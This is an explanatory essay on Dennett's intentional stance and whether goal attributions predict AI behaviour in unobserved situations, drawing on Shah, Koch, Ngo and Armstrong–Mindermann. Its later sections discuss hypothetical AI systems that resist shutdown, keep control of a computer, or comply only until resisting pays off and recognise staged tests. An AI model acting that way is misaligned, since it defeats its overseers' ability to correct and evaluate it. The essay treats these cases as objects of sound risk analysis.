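# The intentional stance and predictions of AI behaviour in novel situations

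## Predicting a system from its beliefs and goals

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it believes and wants, and expecting it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named the strategy and defended it for decades. People use it constantly on one another, and also on animals and some machines. It matters to the study of AI risk because many arguments in that field go from a description of an AI system's goal to a conclusion about what the system would do in circumstances nobody has observed, such as having the means to take power away from people. Researchers disagree about whether the stance supports predictions about such circumstances.

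The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates the difficulty in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) by comparing two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the board and the rules and runs minimax, an algorithm that follows every continuation to its end, assumes the opponent always finds the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up the board in a large table and plays the move listed there. If the table holds the moves minimax would choose, no opponent can tell the two programs apart. Shah then reverses the rule, so that whoever gets three in a row loses.

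Take this position, with X to move and numbers marking the empty squares:

| X | X | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | 6 |
| O | X | 9 |

Under the ordinary rule, both programs play 3, which completes the top row and wins. Any other move would let O complete a line. Under the reversed rule, the table still has the same entry, so the table program plays 3 and loses immediately. The minimax program, given the new rule, plays 9. O must then play either 3, which completes the diagonal, or 6, which completes the middle row, and loses either way. If X had played 6 instead, O could have played 9, forcing X to complete the top row and lose.

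Shah argues that when we say a system is pursuing a goal, we intend the description to predict what the system will do in new situations. "It is trying to win" correctly predicts the minimax program's move under the new rule. The same description fitted the table program equally well in every ordinary game, but it wrongly predicts that program's move under the new rule. We could correct the prediction by giving the table program a stranger goal, playing whatever the table contains. Shah doubts that this should count as a goal, though he admits that he has no theory for separating odd goals from proper ones.

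### Three ways to predict one machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stance by asking how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

The opponent could take the physical stance, which means establishing the machine's exact physical state, applying the laws of nature, and tracing the energy of each input through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This would work in principle, but for chess it would be absurdly laborious. People mostly fall back on the physical stance when something has broken, as when they predict that a computer will not respond because it is not plugged in.

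From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the computer's parts are made of and works through the program's instructions by hand to find the move it will make. The opponent can do this at any convenient level of detail, from whole strategy-generating routines down to single switches. The prediction will be correct as long as nothing breaks down.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even the people who wrote them to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still use the intentional stance, working out the most rational move given the goals of chess, its rules and the machine's information about the board, and expecting the machine to make that move. The same person can switch stances as the task changes. Dennett recommends the intentional stance for playing against the computer, the design stance for redesigning it and the physical stance for repairing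 it.

A design-stance prediction assumes that the machine is in working order. An intentional-stance prediction also assumes that the design is good enough for the machine to find the rational move. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, but, as Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers*, this knowledge is useless once somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium. Similarly, a chess program with a blind spot departs from the rational move there, and the intentional stance gives no way to foresee this. Dennett therefore advised in 1971 that the stance be used where there is reason to think the design is close to optimal and where the physical and design stances are impractical. The reason to expect a near-optimal design is natural selection in the case of animals, and was the programmers' success in the case of the chess computer.

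### The intentional procedure

Dennett's 1981 account of how the prediction works comes down to four steps.

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent. Begin by assuming perfect rationality, and lower the estimate as the system's conduct requires.
2. Attribute the beliefs that the system ought to have, given its place in the world. The working rule is to credit it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special story about how it arose.
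3. Attribute the desires that the system ought to have. For people the list starts with survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and goes on to whatever they believe to be the best means to those ends.
4. Work out what an agent with these beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that.

Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese on the right, so we credit it with knowing where both are. It wants to eat and to avoid danger, so we predict that it will go right. Dennett notes that we can make this prediction without knowing anything about the mouse's training.

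The procedure can sometimes predict behaviour that no one has observed. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to get food by walking four steps to a bar and pushing it with its nose. Suppose the bar is then moved slightly, so that four steps are no longer enough. A law linking the stimulus to the mouse's bodily movements, of the kind the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner sought, predicts that the mouse will take four steps and push its nose into empty air. The intentional stance predicts that it will take a fifth step. This is a thought experiment, but few people would expect the mouse to stop after four steps.

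Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. In chess, the stance seldom picks out one move, but it narrows dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It cannot be used to predict a stockbroker's exact trades, but it may support a confident prediction that he will not buy utilities today. Dennett counts this coarseness as a strength, because such predictions can be made without knowing much about the details. Predictions in arguments about AI risk are also coarse. For example, "It will resist being switched off" does not specify how the system will resist.

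To attribute beliefs to a system, an observer needs to know what it wants, because its goals determine which truths are relevant to it. But to infer those goals from its actions, the observer needs to know what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that an observer can get around this problem with animals, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are safe guesses about what an animal wants, so its actions can reveal its beliefs. There are no similarly safe guesses for a language model, a network trained to predict and produce text. The obvious candidate is reducing training loss, the error score that training drives down, but according to the paper, this goal is probably too abstract to work as a psychological motive. The observer must therefore guess both the model's beliefs and its goals from its actions.

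### Policies, goals and novel situations

A policy is the rule that takes a system from what it observes to what it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines it formally as a function from the system's inputs to a probability for each available decision. How the system computes the function does not matter, so the minimax program and the table program have the same policy for ordinary tic-tac-toe. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the policy with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. A system is goal-directed if its choices continue to serve some goal as circumstances change.

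Definitions of having a goal can be behavioural or structural. A behavioural definition refers only to what the system does or would do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses one by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming the system is optimising that function predicts the decision well. A mouse that wanders a maze at random gets the lowest score for wanting cheese, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best turn gets the highest. A structural definition refers to how the system produces its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard call such definitions mechanistic, and one uses a classifier trained to recognise goal-directedness from the activity inside a neural network.

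A structural account based on search can distinguish the tic-tac-toe programs before they play a game, because only one of them searches. A behavioural account based only on ordinary games must classify them the same way. A behavioural account that also includes what the programs would do under other rules distinguishes them, but applying it requires knowing what they would do.

A novel situation is one that differs from every situation in which the system was trained or tested, in a way that could change the system's behaviour.

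The system may meet new inputs of a familiar kind, such as older patients or questions in another dialect. It may gain new options or powers, as when a program that could only draft payments is authorized to send them, or when a system acquires a way to prevent its own shutdown. Or it may face new stakes, where the inputs and options stay much the same but different things depend on the choice. The reversed tic-tac-toe rule introduced new stakes because it changed the value of a completed row without changing the board or the legal moves. An AI system in a position to disempower people would face both new powers and new stakes, and very likely unfamiliar inputs as well.

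Even unfamiliar inputs can be enough to defeat a prediction. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It has learned exactly what each treatment does for its patients, and it aims to keep as many of them healthy as possible. Then it meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. The researchers write down two causal models of the disease, either of which the AI might have learned. These are the shares of patients who end up healthy, worked out from their equations:

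| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models agree on everything anyone could have observed among the original patients, for whom the AI favours B, but they lead to opposite recommendations for the new patients. The observer knows the AI's goal and assumes it is rational, but still cannot predict what it will do, because the observations don't settle what it believes. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several hypotheses fit all the observations but predict different things elsewhere.

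Bellot and colleagues consider a system that maximises expected utility and has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in training. They prove that an observer who knows exactly what has changed in the system's environment can sometimes rule out some of its choices, and can do so more easily if the new condition was already common in the earlier data. If the system learns only that some part of its environment has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any of its choices.

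Goals can be unclear in the same way as beliefs. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse in the maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. These goals lead to the same behaviour in a maze with one piece of cheese, but not in a grocery store. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that nearly identical AI behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

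### From observed behaviour to catastrophe

Shah gave the name "Misspecified Goal argument" to a common line of thought about AI risk, on which a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. Starting from the observations, it can be set out like this:

1. In every situation that anyone has observed, the system behaves as though it were pursuing some goal, G.
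2. The system therefore has the goal G, and G differs at least slightly from what people want.
3. In a situation that nobody has observed, where the system is able to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, it will do whatever best serves G.
4. For almost any G, what serves it best there includes staying in operation and gaining resources and power.
5. A sufficiently capable system will therefore take power from people and keep it, with catastrophic results.

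Step 4 relies on the thesis of instrumental convergence, that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. Shah quotes the usual illustration, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine sent on an errand has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't finish the errand once it is off. Other arguments for AI risk don't need steps 1 and 2. One reader of Shah's essay replied that people will be tempted to build goal-directed systems on purpose because such systems will be so useful.

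Step 3 is the disputed step, and its size depends on what step 2 means. If "has the goal G" only summarises the behaviour observed so far, the observations support step 2, but step 3 doesn't follow from it. If it means that the system would serve G in any situation, step 3 does follow, but the observations no longer establish step 2. Dennett holds that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs and desires, which leaves open how far that reliability extends. Shah, who accepts the Misspecified Goal argument on the condition that the AI does have goals, objected in 2021 that the stance cannot by itself justify the move to an unobserved catastrophe. His 2018 essay had already distinguished two things people might mean by calling a system goal-directed. They might mean that they know too little about the system to have a better model, or that modelling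 it as goal-directed predicts its behaviour in new situations with high accuracy, and only the second would support step 3.

Suppose a system has behaved in every observed situation as a rational agent with the goal G would. Is that a reason to expect the same when it has new powers and the stakes are much higher? If that record is not enough, what else would we need: facts about how the system works inside, its training, trends across many systems, or something else?

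## The view that successful prediction is all there is to having a goal

Dennett claims that reliable predictability is all there is to having beliefs and desires. On this view, a system believes or wants a particular thing if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief or desire. It follows that once we know how well the intentional stance predicts a machine's behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the machine really has a goal.

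This definition seems to count far too many things as having goals. Dennett, who first gave the paper as a lecture, applies it to the lectern in the room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, and the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new by taking the intentional stance towards it. We already knew that it wouldn't move, and we picked the beliefs and desires to fit. The same reasoning rules out attributing to the tic-tac-toe table program the goal of playing whatever its table contains. We would have to look in the table to predict a move from that goal, so the goal wouldn't help us predict the move.

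### What the Martians would miss

If the stance has to give us predictions that we can't get otherwise, it might seem that we have beliefs only relative to observers as limited as ourselves. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would track the particles on Wall Street and know days ahead which ink marks would appear as the closing Dow Jones average, without treating anybody as wanting anything.

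Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. A Martian who doesn't know this has overlooked a regularity, even though it predicted the event correctly.

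Dennett then imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. From her side of the conversation, they learn that the caller will be home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner, and that she wants him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating what happens at every junction on the route, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work if we did is a matter of fact.

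In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett defends his earlier comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity. No particle sits at an object's centre of gravity, but anyone who knows where it is can predict when the object will tip over. He contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Philosophers attacked the comparison from both sides, some because they thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions and others because they thought they were obviously real.

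The essay also uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A cluster of five cells called a glider crosses an empty grid diagonally, so an observer can predict where it will be much later without updating each cell. The glider is a real pattern in Dennett's sense because an observer can predict its movement from a short description. But if the glider runs into other live cells, the observer usually has to go back to applying the rules to each cell.

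### The pattern and the machinery

Dennett separates two empirical claims. The first, which he thinks nobody can seriously doubt, is that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in their behaviour. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour. The usual version of the second claim is that the brain has a distinct state for each belief, built from parts much as a sentence is built from words, and that physical processes in the brain mirror the steps of reasoning.

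Dennett expected some loose version of the second claim to turn out to be true, but he thought the evidence fell well short of proof. The main argument for it is that when a designer gives a system ten percent more inputs, or words to recognise, its interior tends to become many times more complicated. The brain is finite and fast and keeps learning new things, so it must have some economical way of representing the world, and human language is the only example we have of a system that could do the job. Dennett said that this argument rests on the lack of a known alternative.

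The difference matters for novel situations. If a system represents its goal and works out its actions from that representation and its current beliefs, then changing its beliefs should change its actions rationally. If something else produces the same pattern of behaviour, the pattern could fail in situations where that cause is absent.

We cannot tell from a record of successful predictions which kind of system we have. Dennett himself made this point in 1971. He predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction would hold equally well for Martians who could talk to us, because it assumes only that those asked can get the answer right and want to. It does not depend on any account of how they multiply, so its success cannot confirm one.

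Dennett's 1981 discussion of the thermostat gives behaviour more weight as evidence of what is inside a system. We might credit a simple thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same device, connected to a water tank or a train, would regulate the water level or the speed without any internal change. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until keeping rooms warm is practically the only one left. If this richer device is moved to a different environment, it detects the change and adjusts.

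That is a reason to expect the stance to keep working when circumstances change, because a system that has already adapted to many kinds of change can probably adapt to others. This reasoning is less helpful for changes that test how far a goal extends. The improved thermostat may have heated a house well for years, but that record may not show whether it would lock the owner out of the controls to keep the room warm.

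### Predictions for situations nobody has seen

Unlike a list of past behaviour, the intentional stance often gives predictions for new cases. Chess players regularly reach positions that nobody has played before, and the stance still narrows down a chess computer's reply. Dennett also imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. The event would be unprecedented, but we can predict a good deal of what would follow, which no imaginable extension of physics would let us do in practice. The president would confer with the cabinet and suspend the secretary, reporters would write the story up, and readers would send letters to the editor about the editorials.

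Psychologists have turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation called inverse planning. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from observed actions back to a goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, assume that an agent usually takes efficient steps towards its goal, with occasional mistakes. An observer starts with a probability for each possible goal and raises it for the goals that would have made the observed path likely. To predict a path somewhere new, the observer works out how likely the path would be under each goal and averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable goals:

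P(new path | old paths) = sum over goals of P(new path | goal) × P(goal | old paths)

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a mouse is twenty times as likely to want only the cheese as to want to reach the cheese by way of a certain spot. Each detour through that spot is five times as likely if the mouse means to go there than if it only wants the cheese. After one detour, the odds still favour the simpler goal by four to one. After two, they are five to four against it, and after three, about six to one against.

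Because the goal is separate from the layout, the observer can change the layout and recalculate. Baker and colleagues contrast this with methods that learn which action goes with which situation and fail when an agent has to change its policy for a new environment.

They tested the model on experiments by the psychologists Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. One group of infants watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. A second group watched the same jump with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then saw the obstacle off to one side, while the circle either jumped as before or went straight across. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. The first group looked longer at the jump, which was now a pointless detour, and the second group looked equally long at both. The model's results were similar. Given jumps over an obstacle, it assigned the straight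 path a much higher probability. Given jumps over nothing, it assigned the two paths nearly equal probabilities, because the unexplained detour suggested that the circle wanted to go by that route.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, collected more precise data from 23 adults. In each of eight conditions, participants watched an "alien" cross a grid of 17 by 8 squares to a marked goal. In some conditions, it took fairly direct paths, and in others it repeatedly went out of its way through the same unmarked square. After each of four examples, participants saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through the unmarked square. They rated on a nine-point scale which route the alien would take. The researchers then compared these ratings with the predictions of four models:

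| What the model assumes | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| One destination, possibly with one stop on the way | 0.96 |
| The destination can change during the journey | 0.54 |
| The destination is whatever the latest move points towards | 0.54 |
| One fixed destination and no stops | −0.03 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, so people's expectations came very close to those of an ideal observer who allowed for stops. An observer using the intentional stance can therefore make definite, graded predictions about a situation they have never seen, and people make much the same predictions.

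The study does not show whether such predictions are correct, because the researchers drew the alien's paths and there was no real agent to test the predictions against. They also gave participants the assumption of rationality in advance by telling them that the aliens were intelligent. The models' scores depended heavily on which goals the researchers allowed. All four models assumed an approximately rational agent, but the one that did not allow for stops or changes of destination was useless. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any observed behaviour. People can still infer goals because they begin with a sense of which ones are likely, but an observer of a language model lacks that sense.

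### Why the stance works, and where it stops

Dennett expects the intentional stance to work on people and animals because evolution shaped them, and on a thermostat because engineers designed it. A full explanation of why the stance works would describe the machinery, and in 1981 he said that nobody could yet give one for people.

In 1971, Dennett imagined landing on a distant planet among unfamiliar creatures. If they had evolved by natural selection, he argued, we could expect them to respond appropriately to at least some of the more common events in their environment. We could work out what helps and harms creatures with bodies like theirs, decide which goals and information would serve them best, and predict their behaviour from that. But natural selection gives us no reason to expect appropriate responses to events that their ancestors rarely or never met.

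Dennett concedes other failures besides the alarm clock full of liquid helium, since nobody is perfectly rational and people get tired, forget things and deceive themselves. He compares such cases to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody could draw an ordinary wiring diagram. He holds that when no set of beliefs and desires fits a person's behaviour well, there is no fact about exactly which ones the person has. An observer who keeps finding irrationalities can rely on fewer and fewer inferences and eventually, as Dennett described in 1971, gives up the assumption of rationality and predicts from the design stance. So if an AI system behaved coherently in every test and then erratically once it had new powers, Dennett would not say that it had a hidden goal all along, and it might have no goal in the new situation.

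Training is the closest thing a neural network has to natural selection. It repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its score on a large set of examples, so we have reason to expect the network to do well on the kinds of example that were common in training. As with the creatures on the distant planet, that reason weakens as situations become less like those in which the selection happened.

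Training also resembles design, since developers choose the examples and the score with some purpose in mind. But the programmers of Dennett's chess computer wrote the procedure that chose its moves, whereas a network's developers use training to find one. This makes it unclear whether what the network "ought" to do is what the developers intended or what would get a high score if its behaviour were scored. During training these mostly agree, which is why developers use the score. In a novel situation they can differ, and then Dennett's instruction to predict what the system ought to do can lead to two different predictions.

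### Goals as a matter of behaviour in AI

Applied to AI, this view would have researchers ask how well they can predict a system by treating it as an agent, compared with other methods, rather than whether it is one. Suppose that a language model, given a certain prompt, behaves like someone carrying out a plan. If researchers can't predict this behaviour just as well by working out the likeliest continuation of the text, or by tracing activity through the network, then on this view the model with that prompt is an agent, whatever its interior is like. The same network might not be an agent when given a different prompt.

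On Dennett's view, the model doesn't stop being an agent once engineers understand its machinery completely. If it did, the same thing could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, and he wanted to discourage that reading of his view. Like the Martians, the engineers would have a second way to predict the pattern, but the pattern would still be there.

Someone who holds that being an agent is purely a matter of behaviour can still treat a network's internal workings as evidence of how it will behave. They can also think that studying those workings is the best way to predict its response to unfamiliar inputs.

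A separate argument holds that goal-directedness must depend only on behaviour, because the answers to researchers' questions about it depend only on what AI systems do. Researchers ask whether goal-directed systems would be safe, and whether systems without goals could compete with them. If goal-directedness depended on anything besides behaviour, two systems could behave identically, and so be equally safe, while one was more goal-directed than the other. The concept would then be a poor guide to safety.

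Even if we care only about how an AI behaves, it doesn't follow that successful prediction is all there is to having a goal, because the goal might be a cause of the behaviour. Drivers care about whether a car will stop, which is entirely a matter of how it moves. They still want to know whether the brake pads inside the wheels are worn, because that helps them predict what the car will do on a steep, wet hill where nobody has tried it. Two cars may have stopped equally well on every dry road so far even though only one has worn pads. The concept of a goal must also cover people, since the point is to build AI that does what people want, and it is far from obvious that what we want is just a matter of how we behave.

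The behavioural view can be defended without this argument. Even a structural definition has to pick out structures that lead to certain kinds of behaviour, so we have reason to work out which kinds. The view also accepts that systems have beliefs and desires, which a strict behaviourist might deny, and attributes them based on what a system does and in what circumstances. But to apply a definition that only lists behaviour to a novel situation, we still need some other way to find out what the system would do there.

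### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine meant to show that intelligence cannot be just a matter of behaviour. Its programmers write down and store every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever somebody types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass as an intelligent person for an hour, though it only looks things up. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. By Dennett's definition it seems to be a believer, because anyone who treated it as a person trying to answer questions would predict its behaviour well.

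One reply is that nobody could build a machine that looks up all its answers. Suppose the person at the keyboard types only a hundred words and has ten sensible choices for each. That makes 10^100 possible inputs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real system that converses this well must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage. The same problem of size led Dennett to think that the brain must use compact principles of representation. In practice, then, success across a wide range of situations is evidence that a system does more than look up answers.

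Block could answer that his target was a definition, and that an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. The impossibility of building it matters more for prediction, but it only rules out tables that cover a very wide range of situations. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a complete table for it fits easily on any computer. A system too versatile to be a table might still work by a large set of rules of thumb that suit common cases, without representing any goal. We couldn't infer from its success so far what it would do where those rules don't serve the goal we attribute to it. Predictions about Block's own machine would fail in much the same way when the hour was up, because anyone who had been treating it as a person would expect another reply and the table wouldn't contain one.

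## The view that a further argument is needed

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Jack Koch, under the username jbkjr, recommended Dennett's view to AI safety researchers. Rohin Shah responded the same year by raising a difficulty, similar to the one with Block's machine, for arguments about AI risk.

### Shah's exchange with Koch

Shah thought that Koch had correctly described what people mean by agency, but that this account of agency could not support an argument for AI risk. His objection has four premises and a conclusion:

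1. Treating an AI system as an agent with goals has predicted its behaviour well in the situations observed so far.
2. None of those situations involved human extinction.
3. Arguments for AI risk use the same method to predict that the system will cause human extinction in some later situation.
4. The method's success in the observed situations does not by itself show that it will work in the later one.
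5. These arguments therefore need some other reason to expect that it will.

Shah accepts that past experience can support predictions about the future, so premise 4 is not a general doubt about learning from experience. For example, he is happy to predict that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, will continue an unfamiliar English sentence with more English. He treats novelty as a matter of degree. An unfamiliar sentence about creatures in the sea is hardly novel for GPT-3, while a text in a newly discovered ancient language clearly would be. Premise 4 concerns situations as novel as those that would arise if an AI carried out a plan leading to catastrophe. He thinks we don't yet understand these systems well enough to predict what they would do in such situations.

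Chris Leong, another reader of the essay, gave an example that helps show why the cause of a success matters. A metal ball can seem to have a goal when a magnet is controlling it. Suppose the ball has rolled around every obstacle on a table to reach a coin. Anyone who thinks it wants the coin will expect it to get around the next obstacle too, and will be right until the person holding the magnet leaves the room. Someone who knows about the magnet can predict both the successes and the failure.

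Shah gave three examples of evidence that could fill the gap. The first is detail about mechanism, such as the discovery that a system chooses its actions by searching for those that serve a goal. The second comes from extrapolating empirical trends. If each of a series of increasingly capable systems had kept pursuing the same sort of goal when it gained new options, we would have some reason to expect the next one to do so. The third is analysis of inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some of the policies that fit the training data rather than others.

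Koch replied that researchers using the intentional stance can require their model of a system's beliefs and goals to predict behaviour correctly in situations unlike those they used to build it, as well as to fit past behaviour. To achieve this, they would want the model to match the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases. He thought these assumptions explained why the stance would keep working, but he still wanted to use the stance to define what an agent is. He conceded that the stance alone does not make the case for AI risk. Shah agreed with all of this.

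They had not settled whether the assumptions are true. Researchers can require a model to generalise without knowing whether it does. Checking the model directly in a situation where the system could take power from people would require putting the system in that situation. Until then, the prediction depends on evidence about architecture and training, and two people who accept everything Dennett said can still disagree about that evidence. They can also disagree about whether the word "goal" adds anything once they have the evidence, since an argument from mechanism or training might predict the behaviour directly. Shah has since leaned towards making such predictions without mentioning objectives.

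### What the observer must already know

Richard Ngo, who mentored Koch while he wrote the essay, raised a related objection in his report on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. He later discussed the report in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Ngo argues that the intentional stance gives useful predictions only if the observer already knows which goals a system is likely to have. We don't know this for a neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers. We could borrow our understanding of human goals, but Ngo wants a theory of agency precisely to establish whether that understanding applies to AI.

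Ngo adds that a system can be trying to achieve something without taking the best actions for it. A system that tries and fails may look the same from the outside as one that is trying to do something else. He therefore thinks we need to examine how a system reaches its decisions, and he proposes a list of abilities to look for.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even unlimited observation of behaviour would leave this problem unsolved. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which represents how it turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes it tends to make. Together these produce the policy:

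policy = p(R)

Suppose an observer knows a mouse's complete policy, including what the mouse would do in situations it has never met, and the policy is always to run to the cheese. A rational planner that wants cheese would produce this policy. So would a planner that wants to avoid cheese but always chooses the worst action by its own standards. A planner that runs to the cheese regardless of what it wants would also produce it, in which case the mouse might want anything or nothing.

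Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. To get from the cheese-loving mouse to the perverse one, we only have to reverse the reward and the planner's use of it. Describing the planner that ignores its wants takes little more than describing the policy. An account we would normally accept, with sensible wants and some recognisable mistakes, has to specify which behaviour is mistaken. The policy does not contain that information, so the sensible account will usually be more complicated.

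Despite this result, an observer who knew the mouse's complete policy could predict everything it would do without deciding what it wanted. The difficulty arises when an observer knows only part of an agent's policy and uses goals to fill in the rest, or wants to know what will happen as the agent becomes more competent.

Suppose an AI assistant hands back control of a computer 98 times out of 100 when asked, and stalls the other two times. It might want to hand back control and occasionally blunder, or want to keep control and usually fail to find a way. We can't tell from this record whether to lower our estimate of its rationality, as Dennett's procedure allows, or change our view of its desires. The choice matters a great deal for predicting how a more competent successor with the same desires would behave. The successor would hand back control every time if the assistant wanted to hand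 it back, but much less often if the assistant wanted to keep it.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that assumptions about what an agent wants and which mistakes it makes must come from outside the observed behaviour, which supports Ngo's point.

### A thousand clean tests

An invented example shows how much a good record can tell us. One hypothesis is that an AI system always complies with its operators, and a rival hypothesis is that it complies only while resisting would not benefit it. Both treat the system as a rational agent with a goal, so adopting the intentional stance does not favour either of them. Suppose we initially give the first hypothesis a probability of 95% and the rival 5%. We then run 1,000 tests, and the system complies in all of them.

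Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the rival's new probability:

P(rival | clean record) = 0.05 × L / (0.05 × L + 0.95)

Here L is the chance of a completely clean record if the rival hypothesis is true. The first hypothesis predicts a clean record with certainty. If the rival does too, because resisting would not have benefited the AI in any of the tests, then L is 1 and the rival's probability stays at 5%, however many more tests of the same kind are run.

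Suppose instead that a system of the rival kind would slip once in every 500 tests on average, perhaps by misjudging when resistance would benefit it. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a slip is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13.5%. A clean record then reduces the rival's probability to about 0.7%.

| Tests, all of which the system passes | Chance of this record if the rival is true | Rival's probability afterwards |
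|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests, rival never slips | 100% | 5% |
| 1,000 tests, rival slips once in 50,000 | 98% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 tests, rival slips once in 500 | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 tests that make resisting seem worthwhile, rival resists in 3 out of 10 | 2.8% | 0.15% |

Tests help decide between the hypotheses only to the extent that the hypotheses predict different results. Ten tests that might tempt a system fitting the rival hypothesis to resist can therefore provide more evidence than 1,000 that would not. Researchers can try to stage such temptations, but a system that recognises them as staged has no reason to act on them, so the hypotheses again predict the same result.

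The example also shows why Shah asks for other evidence. When the tests cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, they leave our initial probability unchanged. We would have to justify the 5% from what we know about how developers trained the system or how it works inside. Someone who thought those facts favoured the rival might start at 60%, and the same 1,000 clean tests would leave them at 60%.

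Shah reasons similarly about how well AI systems behave now. By December 2025, he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. When Wiblin asked how much it reassured him that existing models seemed helpful and easy to steer, Shah said not particularly. His original worry was about systems whose arguments people would struggle to follow and whose reasoning might be too alien to monitor, and he thought the models of the time were not yet like that. Their good behaviour was therefore weak evidence about how well the same methods would work on such systems.

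### Probable or predictive

In 2023, Shah restated his objection as a dilemma about the word "objective". An argument for AI risk that relies on objectives needs a notion of objective that is both probable and predictive. A notion is probable if we have good reason to expect future AI systems to have objectives in that sense. It is predictive if knowing a system's objective would let us work out how the system will act in novel situations. Shah argues that no available notion meets both conditions.

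An argument that future systems will have objectives, and that having them is dangerous, must use "objective" in the same sense for both claims. If it uses an undemanding sense for the first and a demanding sense for the second, its conclusion does not follow. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a scenario for catastrophe into an account of how people get AGI and an account of how AGI leads to catastrophe, and he similarly asks that "AGI" mean the same thing in both.

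Shah's notions of objective fall under the structural and behavioural definitions introduced earlier. One structural notion takes the objective from the training process. In reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by scoring its actions, the objective would be the reward function that assigns the scores. Any system trained this way certainly has an objective in this sense. But systems do not generally keep pursuing the reward function when circumstances change. Most break down, and a few competently pursue something else, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Shah leaves open whether future systems will be different.

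Under another structural notion, the trained network is assumed to carry out some kind of search, and its objective is the measure that guides that search. On a strict reading, a particular circuit does the searching, and we could infer a good deal about what the system would do from the measure it uses. But Shah sees no strong reason to expect future networks to contain such a circuit. On a loose reading, the network need only do something that resembles search, which is easier to believe but lets us infer much less about its behaviour. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records a related doubt about whether future systems will divide neatly into an objective and a model of the world.

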